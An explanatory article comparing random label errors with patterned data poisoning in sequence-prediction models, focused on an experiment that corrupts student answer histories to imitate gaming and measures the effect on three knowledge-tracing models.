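# Random errors and patterned poisoning in the training data of sequence-prediction models

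## What random errors and patterned poisoning are, and how their damage is measured

A sequence-prediction model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models, the best-known kind, give every possible next word a probability. After the words "The capital of France is", a good language model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Knowledge tracing, a technique from educational software, works with a much smaller vocabulary. It uses one student's record of answers, such as right, right, wrong, right, to estimate the chance that the student will get the next question right.

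Both kinds of model learn from records of past sequences that contain mistakes. Some mistakes are accidents, such as a mis-scored quiz or a garbled web page, and others follow a rule, sometimes because somebody planted them. In an experiment on models that predict students' answers, random errors did far more damage than patterned ones, although learning theorists usually treat deliberate corruption as the worse threat.

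In a sequence, the label at one step is often part of the input at the next, whereas in ordinary classification the input (a photograph) and the label ("cat") are separate. If a database wrongly lists Tuesday's answer as incorrect, the model trains on a false label for Tuesday, and then on a false history when it predicts Wednesday's answer.

### Kinds of corruption

A random error is a corruption whose place and content do not depend on the surrounding data. For example, a program produces random errors if it reverses each recorded answer with 5% probability, regardless of the student or question. Patterned poisoning is corruption that follows a rule, such as a fixed run of answers or a fixed response to a certain phrase. It can be deliberate or accidental. For example, faulty software may write the same wrong entry whenever a certain situation comes up.

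The poisoning ratio, written e below, is the share of the training data that is corrupt. It depends on whether the data is counted in records, labels or tokens (the words and word pieces that language models process). If each student's record contains 100 answers and one of them is false, 1% of the labels are corrupt but 100% of the records are. With random errors, the share of answers overwritten can also differ from the share made false. Overwriting a right-or-wrong answer with a coin toss leaves it correct half the time, so overwriting 20% of the answers makes only about 10% of them false.

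A model trained on partly corrupt data learns from a mixture:

P_mix = (1 − e) · P_clean + e · P_bad

P_clean is the probability distribution of the clean data, and P_bad is that of the corrupt data. The formula holds for the data as a whole and within any one context (a particular history of answers or run of words). Within a context, e is the corrupt share of that context's data, which can differ enormously from the corrupt share of the whole.

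If 10,000 of a million training sentences are bad, e is 1%. The corruption is separable if, for example, every bad sentence opens with a nonsense phrase that no clean sentence contains. The local share is then 100% after that phrase and zero everywhere else, so a model with enough capacity can learn the clean and bad sentences separately and lose nothing on ordinary text. The corruption is overlapping if the bad sentences have the same openings as the clean ones, in the same proportions. The local share is then 1% everywhere, and the model has to make a single prediction for both. If the clean data give some word a probability of 0.90 and the bad data give it 0.10, the best prediction for the mixture is 0.892, a small loss. But if all 10,000 bad sentences fall in one ordinary context that has only 20,000 clean ones, the local share there is a third, and the best prediction drops to 0.63.

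Patterned poisoning can be separable from clean data or overlap with it, depending on where the pattern sits. Random label flips overlap with clean data more or less by definition, since they occur wherever clean data do. Random content is harder to classify, because a page of random characters looks unlike an ordinary page, and a model may be able to tell it apart by that alone.

### Overall damage, attack success and AUC

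Overall damage is the loss of accuracy on ordinary, uncorrupted test data. Attack success rate is how often the model does what the poisoner wanted in the targeted context. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, similarly distinguishes attacks on a model's availability, which disrupt the whole system, from attacks on its integrity, which may plant a backdoor without changing normal predictions. The two measures can move independently because large networks have spare capacity. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, note that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples without much loss of performance on benign ones. The same corruption can therefore look devastating or trivial in a study that reports only one measure, depending on which one it reports.

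Researchers often measure the accuracy of right-or-wrong predictions by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model predicts each student's chance of answering correctly. It gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 to three students who then answer correctly, and 0.45 and 0.20 to two who answer wrongly. There are six ways to pair a student who answered correctly with one who answered wrongly. The model ranks five of these pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order (0.40 against 0.45), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

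The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted chances, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83. But a rule that predicts "correct" for every chance above one half would then predict it for no one, and its accuracy would fall from four in five to two in five.

### The arithmetic of flipped labels

A symmetric flip reverses a binary label with the same probability p whichever value it has. Let P be the true chance of a positive label in some context. The recorded label is positive if it was positive and stayed so, or if it was negative and flipped:

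(1 − p) · P + p · (1 − P) = p + (1 − 2p) · P

This is the mixture formula again, with p as the poisoning ratio and 1 − P as the bad distribution. As long as p is below one half, a context with a higher true chance also has a higher recorded chance. A chance of exactly one half does not change, and every other chance moves towards one half.

The distance between cases shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of records, so detecting half the distance takes four times the data. In general, the data needed grow as 1/(1 − 2p)², so (1 − 2p)² is a rough measure of the usable signal.

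| Flip probability p | True 0.90 becomes | True 0.60 becomes | True 0.20 becomes | Usable signal | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 1.2 times |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 4 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | no amount is enough |

Ten thousand labels with a quarter of them flipped thus carry about as much signal as 2,500 clean ones. Even flipping 10% of the labels removes more than a third of the signal.

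A one-way flip changes labels in one direction only, such as from correct to incorrect. If it changes a share q of the positives, the recorded chance is (1 − q) · P. The chances again keep their order, for any q below 1, but they all move towards zero, and one half is no longer a fixed point. With q at 25%, a true chance of 0.60 becomes 0.45, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5. A model trained on such labels can therefore keep its AUC and still make many more wrong yes-or-no predictions.

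Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, put both sorts of flip into one framework and proved that a learner can optimise AUC without knowing the flip rates. The reason takes a line of algebra. Let a be the share of recorded positives that are really negative, and b the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. A pair with both labels right contributes the true AUC, a pair with both wrong contributes its reverse, and a pair with one wrong label compares two cases of the same kind and contributes a coin toss. Added up:

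AUC on recorded labels = (1 − a − b) · (true AUC) + (a + b)/2

When a + b is below 1, the model with the highest AUC on the recorded labels also has the highest AUC on the true labels. Menon and colleagues therefore call AUC "corruption-immune." This result assumes plenty of data, so it doesn't help a learner who has too few records to find that model.

### Two conditions

All of this arithmetic holds only if the flips are independent of the inputs and the inputs are clean. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, built both conditions into the model of random classification noise that later theorists adopted. In that model, a reliable process picks each example and a separate, unreliable process labels it, making errors independently at a fixed rate below one half.

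They also gave an example of what goes wrong when errors are not independent of the input. Input A makes up 10% of cases and input B the other 90%, and both are truly positive. The labeller mislabels 60% of the As and 48% of the Bs. The true rule, "both are positive", then disagrees with 49.2% of the recorded labels, while the false rule, "only B is positive", disagrees with 47.2%. The false rule fits better, and more data will only strengthen the evidence for it, although fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

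Input-dependent flips do not always do this much damage. If the flip rate depends only on the input and stays below one half for every input, the more common label for each input remains the more common one, so a sufficiently flexible model still learns the right yes-or-no answers. The ranking of inputs by probability is easier to disrupt. If 40% of its labels are flipped, an input with a true probability of 0.90 appears to have a probability of 0.58, which ranks it below an input with a probability of 0.70 and no flips. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan proved that classification is robust to input-dependent noise in this sense, and that AUC is robust to a broad class of noise that depends on both input and label.

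Clean inputs are the harder condition to meet for sequences. Angluin and Laird warned that their model does not fit a noisy transmission line, where the example may change along with its label. The same problem arises with a student's answer history if the flipped answers are fed back as inputs. With 10% of answers flipped at random, a history of ten answers is entirely correct only 35% of the time, and with 25% flipped, under 6% of the time. The factor (1 − 2p)² accounts for the damage to the labels but not to the histories.

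### What theory leads one to expect

Theorists ask how much corruption a learner can bear and still find, with high probability, a rule whose error is below some tolerance t. Angluin and Laird's answer for random classification noise was to pick the rule that disagrees least often with the recorded labels. A rule that errs on a share d of clean cases disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of p + (1 − 2p) · d, the flip formula once more, while the true rule disagrees at the rate p. Any rule worse than the tolerance therefore trails the true one by at least t · (1 − 2p), and enough examples will expose it. For N candidate rules and a failure probability δ, this many are sufficient:

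2 · ln(2N/δ) / (t² · (1 − 2p)²)

With 1,000 rules, a tolerance of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 2,100 examples without noise, 8,500 at a flip rate of 25% and 212,000 at 45%. Learning at the higher rates therefore takes much more data but is still possible. The learner does not need to know the flip rate beforehand, since it can be estimated from the same kind of data. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, though Angluin and Laird also gave a fast method for one important class of logical formulas.

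Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a much harsher case, in which an adversary replaces each example, input included, with some fixed probability. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any class of rules, no learner can reach an error tolerance of t unless the probability of replacement is below t/(1 + t). For a learner that must be 90% accurate, t is 0.1, so fewer than one example in eleven can be bad.

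Their proof shows why more data cannot help. Suppose there are two candidate rules. If the first is true, 90% of genuine positive examples are of type v and 10% are of type u, while type w is negative. If the second is true, 90% are v and 10% are w, while u is negative. An adversary who controls one example in eleven supplies w in the first case and u in the second. Either way, eleven positive examples contain on average nine v, one u and one w. If the adversary does the same with the negative examples, the two cases produce identical data, and the learner can only guess which rule is true. Random flips at about that rate would only have increased the amount of data needed by about half.

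*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates this contrast, which remains the standard view. Learners can reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random noise at any rate bounded away from one half, while under adversarial noise the error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate. But Kearns and Li's theorem is about the worst that an adversary could do when trying to maximise error on ordinary cases. A fixed run of answers in a student database also follows a rule, but nobody chose that rule for its effect on overall accuracy. The theorem does not imply that such a pattern does more harm than random errors, or any harm at all.

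### Chosen flips against random ones

Early experiments did bear out the theorists' ranking, at least for flips that somebody had optimised. They used support vector machines, a type of classifier that was then very popular and that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, made a preliminary investigation of how these classifiers hold up when an adversary tampers with the labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, then compared four ways of spending the same budget of flips:

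- at random;
- on the cases nearest the boundary, as a careless labeller might;
- on the cases furthest from the boundary;
- by an optimisation method called ALFA, which looks for false labels that the clean classifier would reject and the retrained classifier will fit well.

On artificial data with 100 training points and 20 flips, ALFA raised the error of a classifier with a curved boundary from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Random flips hardly changed the error. Xiao and colleagues went on to ten real datasets and recorded what percentage of the labels each strategy had to flip before the classifier was no better than guessing. These are some of the results for 200 training examples:

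| Dataset and boundary | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a, curved | 31.5 | 74.9 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| covtype, curved | 6.6 | 55.8 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| satimage, curved | 41.8 | 68.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| dna, straight | 42.5 | 51.6 | 45.8 | 44.2 |

In most cases ALFA needed far fewer flips than random flipping did, though on the dna data with a straight boundary, random flipping needed slightly fewer. Biggio and colleagues had designed a variant of the classifier to withstand label noise. It resisted random flips, but ALFA still damaged it badly.

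Nearest-first flips follow a rule, yet they did the least harm of all, much less than random flips. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the way support vector machines inherently tolerate errors close to the boundary. So even in the experiments that supported the theory, the harm came from choosing flips for their effect on the boundary, not from the flips having a pattern.

Recent work on targeted attacks mostly examines whether a poisoner can change the prediction for one particular test case and leave the rest alone. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers by poisoning 1% of the training images. The poisoned images kept their correct labels and were altered too faintly for people to notice. For 100 pictures of planes and all nine possible wrong classes, the average attack success rate was 78.94%.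 Such attacks barely change overall accuracy, so they would count as very little damage by the measure used in the support vector machine experiments.

Attack success also varied widely around the average. About 59% of the attacks on planes worked in every trial, and about 17% worked less than 40% of the time. The difference depended largely on how consistently a clean model had classified the picture correctly during its own training. Attack success was 47.28% for the planes it got right most consistently and 93.83% for those it got right least consistently. This gap can depend on the poisoning ratio. For pictures of dogs, Xu and colleagues found success above 96% in both groups at a ratio of 1%. At 0.1%, success was 66% for the less consistently classified pictures and 26% for the more consistently classified ones.

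## An experiment on models that predict students' answers

In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) corrupted students' answer histories in three ways and trained knowledge-tracing models on them. Random errors did by far the most damage, unlike in most of the support vector machine experiments. One patterned corruption did a little damage, and the other did almost none.

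### Gaming the system

All three corruptions imitate things that students do. In 2004, Baker, Corbett and colleagues described "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. Students who do this get right answers and move through a lesson by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help, without thinking about the material. Some ask for hints repeatedly until the software gives them the answer. Others type 1, 2, 3 and so on until it accepts one. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from cheating because it exploits loopholes without breaking any rule.

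They watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, work with a mathematics tutor, and made 563 observations of 20 seconds each. Students were gaming in 3% of the observations, and 24% of the students did it at least once. The eight who gamed most often averaged 44% on the final test, while students never seen gaming averaged 78%. The heavy gamers also knew less at the start, but 24 non-gamers with similarly low starting scores averaged 68%. With only eight heavy gamers, the difference between their average and that of these 24 students was not quite statistically significant.

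Knowledge tracing models treat each answer as evidence of what the student knows, so gaming misleads them. A student who copies the answer from a hint leaves a record that looks like mastery. To measure the harm directly, researchers would need large datasets in which experts had marked every instance of gaming, which is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues instead added artificial gaming to existing records in chosen amounts, as a poisoner might. They define data poisoning as the deliberate submission of misleading data to corrupt a model. Students who game are trying to finish the exercise rather than corrupt the model, so the analogy fits their effect on the data better than their motive.

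### The data and the models

Both datasets come from mathematics software in American schools.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Software | ASSISTments | Cognitive Tutor |
| Students | 1,709, middle school | 59, high school |
| Records | 942,752 | 240,237 |
| Content | 101 mathematical concepts | 87 algebra skills |
| Period | 2004–2006 | one school year |
| Records per student | about 550 | about 4,070 |

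Both datasets already contained gaming, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose them. Levin, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* that human coders labelled 5.5% of short clips as gaming in Cognitive Tutor data from the same source. The "clean" models in the experiment were therefore trained on data with no added gaming, but some gaming was already present.

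Liu and colleagues picked one model from each of the three main families of knowledge tracing:

- Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) estimates the chance that a student has mastered a skill and updates it after every answer.
- The Additive Factors Model (AFM) is a logistic regression that predicts the next answer from the student, the skill and the number of times the student has practised that skill.
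- Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT) is a neural network that processes a student's answers in order and, after each one, outputs the chance of a right answer on every skill.

BKT has four parameters for each skill: the chance that a student knew it at the start, the chance of learning it at each step, the chance of a slip (a wrong answer despite knowing the skill) and the chance of a lucky guess. If K is the current chance that the student knows the skill, then

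chance of a right answer = K · (1 − slip) + (1 − K) · guess

With K at 0.60, a slip chance of 0.10 and a guess chance of 0.20, the predicted chance of a right answer is 0.62. A right answer then raises K to 0.87 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.16, before the model adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill.

AFM uses the number of earlier attempts but not whether they succeeded. DKT uses both the skill and the result of every attempt. Liu and colleagues used the DKT code from *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization* (Yeung and Yeung, 2018), which describes the input for each attempt as a string of zeros and ones twice as long as the list of skills. One 1 shows which skill the student practised, and a second 1 appears only if the answer was right. The standard form of BKT treats skills as independent, whereas in DKT a wrong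 answer on ordering fractions can change the prediction for ordering decimals.

### Three ways to corrupt a record

For the random errors, Liu and colleagues changed correct answers to incorrect ones and set the response time to one second. They meant this to imitate students who guess or who fool around with the software, for instance by typing nonsense. They chose one second because earlier research had linked responses under five seconds to guessing, or under three seconds for problems that need little reading. A summary table in the paper lists only "flip correctness labels", which could mean flips in both directions, but the detailed description mentions only flips from correct to incorrect. This corruption leaves out the correct answers that real guessers sometimes give.

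To simulate hint abuse, Liu and colleagues picked students and questions at random and inserted three to five hint requests, half a second to a second apart. After the last request they added a correct answer with a response time of half a second, as if the student had copied it. They left out the answer for half of the hint requests, to imitate students who click through the hints and submit nothing. They expected this corruption to make the models overestimate students' ability.

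The sequential pattern imitates students who try the options in order. If C is the correct option, the record shows A, then B, then C, each within two seconds. The first two attempts count as incorrect and the last as correct.

Suppose a student's true record on four questions is right, right, wrong, right. A random error on the second question makes it right, wrong, wrong, right. The sequential pattern replaces that same right answer with wrong, wrong, right. Hint abuse puts a burst of hint requests before a right answer. All three corruptions also change response times, but the only features Liu and colleagues list for their models are the student, the skill and whether the answer was correct.

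Liu and colleagues used hint abuse on the first dataset only, and say that the software behind the second has no function for requesting hints. This is puzzling, because Levin and colleagues describe hint requests in the Cognitive Tutor of 2005 and use them as features for detecting gaming. Perhaps Liu and colleagues received a copy of the data without the hint requests.

Liu and colleagues applied each corruption at poisoning ratios of 5%, 25% and 50%. They do not specify what the percentages refer to, and the severity of the corruption depends on it. In a training set of 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, flipping half of the right answers leaves 350 right, while flipping 500 right answers, half of the whole set, leaves only 200. With insertions, adding 500 false records to 1,000 real ones makes a third of the enlarged set corrupt. Whatever the percentages refer to, only the lowest ratio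 is near the amounts of gaming that observers have reported, and the 50% condition is a stress test.

### Training and testing

Liu and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and corrupted only the training data. They trained each model on the original and corrupted versions, and tested all of them on uncorrupted data. The experiment therefore measures overall damage, not an attack success rate, because the simulated students were not trying to make the model do anything in particular.

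They divided the data in two ways. In the student split, each student is wholly in the training set or wholly in the test set, as when a school trains a model on one year's pupils and uses it on the next year's. In the skill split, they chose a random fifth of the students separately for each skill and put those students' work on that skill in the test set. One student's work on fractions might then be in the test set while their work on decimals is in the training set. Under both splits, every skill in the test set also appears in the training set, so even the skill split does not test the models on new skills.

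The results are relative changes in AUC:

change = (AUC after corruption − original AUC) / original AUC × 100%

Because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5, a relative drop in AUC understates how much predictive ability a model has lost. If the original AUC is 0.80, a drop of 15.2% brings it to 0.68, and the model's lead over guessing falls by about 40%, from 0.30 to 0.18. The article reports the relative changes but not the original AUCs. For details, it refers to an archive of code and full results, which Liu, Li and colleagues published as *Supplementary Materials* (2026).

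### Results

| Corruption | Average change in AUC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | −15.2% | both |
| Hint abuse | −1.83% | first only |
| Sequential pattern | about zero | both |

The damage from random errors varied a good deal with the model, the dataset and the split. These are the individual results that Liu and colleagues single out, all from the high end of the poisoning range:

| Model | Dataset | Split | Change in AUC |
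|---|---|---|---|
| AFM | second | by skill | −28.08% |
| DKT | first | by skill | −23.8% |
| DKT | first | by student | −18.2% |
| AFM | first | by student | −7.54% |

The largest drop would reduce an AFM's AUC from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, or from 0.80 to 0.58.

Liu and colleagues infer that random errors do more harm under the skill split than under the student split. The two DKT results, which come from the same dataset, support this. The two AFM results are weaker evidence because they come from different datasets as well as different splits, so the dataset could account for much of the gap. Liu and colleagues also call AFM the model most sensitive to random errors because of its 28.08% drop. But on the first dataset under the student split, DKT lost more than twice as much as AFM.

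The sequential pattern hardly affected AFM on the second dataset, with changes of −0.01% under the skill split and −0.13% under the student split. On the first dataset, AFM gained 0.35% under the student split but lost 5.17% under the skill split. A loss of that size would lower an AUC of 0.80 to 0.76, so the pattern can do harm in some cases even when the average change is near zero.

Hint abuse has the most complete set of published figures:

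| Model and split | 5% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM, by skill | −6.82% | −7.74% | −8.60% |
| AFM, by student | +0.18% | +1.23% | +0.88% |
| BKT, by student | +0.83% | −2.32% | −0.33% |
| DKT, by student | −0.13% | −0.27% | −0.66% |

BKT also lost less than AFM under the skill split. If the average of −1.83% gives equal weight to all 18 combinations of model, split and ratio, AFM under the skill split accounts for about 70% of the total, and the other 15 combinations average −0.65%. Hint abuse was thus a moderate problem for AFM under the skill split and a very small one otherwise.

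More corruption generally did more damage, but the damage grew far more slowly than the corruption. Liu and colleagues report that the drops at a 50% corruption ratio were two to three times those at 5%. A model that lost 15% of its AUC at the highest ratio would therefore have lost between 5% and 7.5% at the lowest. The published hint-abuse figures fit this pattern poorly. AFM's loss under the skill split grew by only a quarter between the lowest ratio and the highest, DKT's grew fivefold from almost nothing, and BKT did worst at the middle ratio. With the sequential pattern, the changes stayed small at every ratio.

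Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, random seeds, error bars or significance tests, so the small changes are hard to interpret. A neural network can perform slightly better or worse each time it is trained, and a different random choice of test students would also change the AUC. In the second dataset, a fifth of the students is only about 12 people. Under hint abuse, BKT went from a gain to a loss and most of the way back, which could easily be chance, as could all the gains in the table. The ranking of the corruptions is better supported, because random errors did the most damage throughout the experiments and their average effect was about eight times that of hint abuse.

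### The authors' conclusions and the limits they name

Liu and colleagues conclude that unstructured noise disrupts knowledge-tracing models more than patterned or context-specific corruption does. They think the small effect of the sequential pattern reflects some robustness, but also a failure to detect that the students in question were not really learning.

They also describe possible effects in a classroom. Tutoring software uses a model's estimates to choose exercises, so students who abuse hints might get problems that are too hard for them, and students who guess might have to keep practising what they already know. A model trained on everyone's data could also become less accurate for students who do neither. These effects are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, since it measured only how well the models predicted answers.

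Liu and colleagues' main practical suggestion is to borrow methods for detecting poisoned data. Existing gaming detectors mostly learn from examples that people have labelled, and they often do badly on new software or new groups of students. Many poisoning detectors work without labels by finding statistically unusual records. The researchers expect such methods to be cheaper and transfer better, though they might need more computation and might at first flag honest students. The researchers did not build or test a detector.

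The researchers acknowledge that both datasets cover only mathematics and that they did not examine individual skills, so the experiment cannot show whether harder skills are more vulnerable. They also relied mainly on overall AUC and left for future work the effects on estimates of mastery and on the exercises students receive.

That last limit matters most for hint abuse. If the corruption made a model overestimate every student without changing their order, the AUC would not change. Even a model trained on ordinary data can have faults that AUC doesn't reveal. Yeung and Yeung found that DKT sometimes raised its estimate for a skill just after a student answered a question on that skill incorrectly. They largely corrected this without making the model worse at predicting the next answer.

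## Why flipped answers hurt the student models and patterned ones hardly did

A false answer can distort a knowledge-tracing model both as a label and as part of a student's history. BKT, AFM and DKT use that history in different ways, so the same false answer damages each model differently.

### A false answer in BKT

For each skill, BKT starts a student at some chance of mastery, the prior, and revises it after every answer. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, describe the software library that Liu and colleagues used for this model. If K is the current chance of mastery, Bayes' theorem gives

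K after a right answer = K · (1 − slip) / [K · (1 − slip) + (1 − K) · guess]

K after a wrong answer = K · slip / [K · slip + (1 − K) · (1 − guess)]

The model then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

next K = revised K + (1 − revised K) · learn

The standard version assumes that students never forget. Take the same example as before, with K at 0.60, a slip chance of 0.10 and a guess chance of 0.20, and add a learning chance of 0.10. After a right answer, the learning step takes K from 0.87 to 0.88. If a random error turns that answer into a wrong one, the learning step brings K only from 0.16 to 0.24. The sequential pattern puts "wrong, wrong, right" in place of the right answer, and K ends up in between:

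| Recorded answers | K afterwards | Predicted chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right (the true record) | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Wrong (the flipped record) | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A student who fails twice and then gets the idea also produces "wrong, wrong, right". With these parameters, BKT gives that sequence a probability of 7.0%, and "right, wrong, wrong" only 4.8%. Without the learning step, the two would be equally likely. The pattern therefore fits BKT's model of a student learning the skill, although the student has only worked through the options.

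The test histories are clean, so the false values of K do not carry over to the test. BKT keeps only its four parameters for each skill from training, so corruption can lower its AUC only by distorting them.

### A false answer in AFM

AFM keeps no running estimate of mastery. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey of the field, gives its equation, which for a question on a single skill is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = θ + β + γ · T

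Here p is the chance of a right answer, θ is the student's ability, β is the easiness of the skill, γ is the benefit of each attempt at it, and T is the number of attempts the student has already made. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when p is one half.

T counts attempts whether or not they are correct (*Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model*, 2024), so a flipped answer gives AFM a false label but leaves T correct. Angluin and Laird's theory covers this case of false labels but correct inputs, so AFM should cope fairly well with random flips when it has plenty of data.

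T does change when there are extra records. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical values from 27 educational datasets: a student starts at about 65% accuracy on a skill and gains 0.09 in log-odds with each attempt. After five attempts, the student has a 74% chance of answering correctly. Adding two fake attempts to the record would raise the prediction to 78%.

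Padding the record can also distort γ when AFM is fitted. Lee and colleagues refitted an extended AFM, which gives each student a separate learning rate, using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread of students' initial knowledge hardly changed, but the estimated spread of their learning rates rose by a median of 118%. The average learning rate also shifted substantially. Although they removed real records rather than adding false ones, their result suggests that the model's learning-rate estimates are sensitive to how many records each student has.

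The student's ability, θ, may explain why the patterned attacks hurt AFM under the skill split but not under the student split. Under the skill split, the test students also appear in the training data, and AFM uses the θ that it fitted to their corrupted records. If the added records fall more heavily on some students than on others, the fitted θ values rank the students in the wrong order. Under the student split, the test students are new, so they have no fitted θ for the attack to distort. Hint abuse and the sequential pattern both fit this explanation on the first dataset, where each worsened AFM's results by at least 5% under the skill split and slightly improved them under the student split. The explanation fails on the second dataset, where the sequential pattern worsened AFM's results by only 0.01% under the skill split.

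### A false answer in DKT

DKT summarises a student's whole history in a list of numbers, h, and updates it after every answer:

new h = f(old h, x)

y = σ(W · new h + b)

Here x is the input for the latest answer, and y holds the predicted chances for all the skills. The function f and the weights W and b come from training, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1.

During training, DKT compares its prediction for the next question, y, with the recorded answer. The penalty is −ln(y) if the recorded answer is right and −ln(1 − y) if it is wrong. If DKT predicts 0.90 and the student answers correctly, the penalty is 0.11. If a random error has flipped that answer, the penalty is 2.30, and training pushes the prediction down. The flipped answer then becomes an input, changes h, and can affect all later predictions for every skill. *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased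 Knowledge Tracing* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for natural errors, in which noise from guesses and slips propagates and accumulates through deep sequential models.

DKT also learns how much weight to give a wrong answer. Suppose 70% of the original answers are right and random errors turn half of those into wrong ones. Then 54% of the recorded wrong answers were originally right. A model trained on such data learns to give wrong answers little weight, and it still does so on the test data, where all the wrong answers are genuine.

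Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Knowledge Tracing for Alleviating Cognitive Bias*, trained DKT on ordinary ASSISTments data and found that it gave high scores on concepts that most students get right, even when the student in question answered incorrectly. DKT thus relies partly on how easy each skill is. Uniform flips from right to wrong make every skill look harder but leave the easy ones looking easier than the hard ones, so DKT should keep the accuracy it gets from these differences.

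### The authors' explanations

Liu and colleagues offer three reasons why the sequential pattern did so little harm. One is that BKT's guess and slip parameters absorb it as carelessness and luck. But those parameters absorb random flips much better. If a share q of right answers turns into wrong ones at random, the corrupted data still follow a BKT model exactly, with the same prior and learning chance and with

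new slip = 1 − (1 − slip) · (1 − q)

new guess = guess · (1 − q)

With q at one half, the slip chance in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.55 and the guess chance falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The sequential pattern fits BKT less well, because BKT treats each slip as independent of the last, whereas the pattern always has two wrong answers in a row and then a right one. If absorption protected the model, BKT should have handled random errors at least as well as the pattern.

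Absorption also does harm. With the new parameters, a right answer is as strong a sign of mastery as before, but a wrong answer lowers K from 0.60 to only 0.48 instead of the correct 0.16. BKT may also fail to find the best parameters in a small dataset. In simulations, Badrinath and colleagues found that about 50 students were enough for the fitted values to settle. The second dataset has 59 students, but the student split leaves only about 47 for training, and random errors further reduce the usable signal.

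The explanation for DKT is that it learns the pattern as a regularity, while random errors break up the sequence. Patterned answers are easier to predict than random ones. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, generated two sets of artificial answers, both about half right. Answers in the first set were right or wrong at random, while each answer in the second repeated the previous one 95% of the time. A simple sequence predictor was right 50.1% of the time on the random set and 94.5% on the patterned set.

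However, Jiang and colleagues tested their predictor on the same kind of sequences it had been predicting. Liu and colleagues trained on patterned data and tested on clean data, where a model that has learned the pattern should make mistakes. In the BKT example, a student with two wrong answers in a row has a 29% chance of getting the next one right. If a quarter of all such pairs in the training data come from the pattern, which always continues with a right answer, the chance in that data is 47%. A model that learned the higher figure would overestimate every student whose two wrong answers were genuine, unless it could distinguish those answers from the pattern.

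Liu and colleagues' last explanation is that when there is a lot of gaming, the false records offset one another across skills and students. This can hardly happen between skills in BKT, which fits each skill's parameters to that skill's answers alone. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) notes that mastery of one skill does not influence another in BKT. AFM and DKT do share information across skills, so some offsetting is possible in those models. But random errors are spread across skills and students too, and they did severe damage. Offsetting at high ratios also cannot explain why the gaming pattern did so little damage at 5%.

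They give a separate reason for AFM's large loss under random errors: noise disturbs the cumulative effect of correct and incorrect answers. Standard AFM has no such effect, since it counts attempts regardless of result. The explanation would suit Performance Factors Analysis, a related model that counts successes and failures separately.

Another possibility is that the original data already contained the sequential pattern. According to *BKT-LSTM* (2020), ASSISTments gives students a new problem once they answer the current one correctly. If the log includes every try, many honest students will have left runs of wrong answers ending in a right one, and so will the gaming students already in the data. Adding more of these runs would then change the models very little. An analyst could check this by counting how often they occur in the original records.

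### Response times that the models never received

Liu and colleagues gave all the false answers response times of two seconds or less, but the models did not receive response times. In the models' input, a false wrong answer was identical to a genuine one.

If the models had used response times, they could have distinguished much of the corrupted data from the clean data. *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (2026) uses response time as a proxy for effort. It models the logarithm of the time as an overall average plus one adjustment for the student and another for the skill. Under this model, a one-second answer stands out if the student usually takes half a minute on that kind of question. A DKT that also received response times could learn that such answers are weak evidence of knowledge, whether they were random or followed a fixed order.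 The large gap between the effects of random and patterned corruption might then shrink or disappear.

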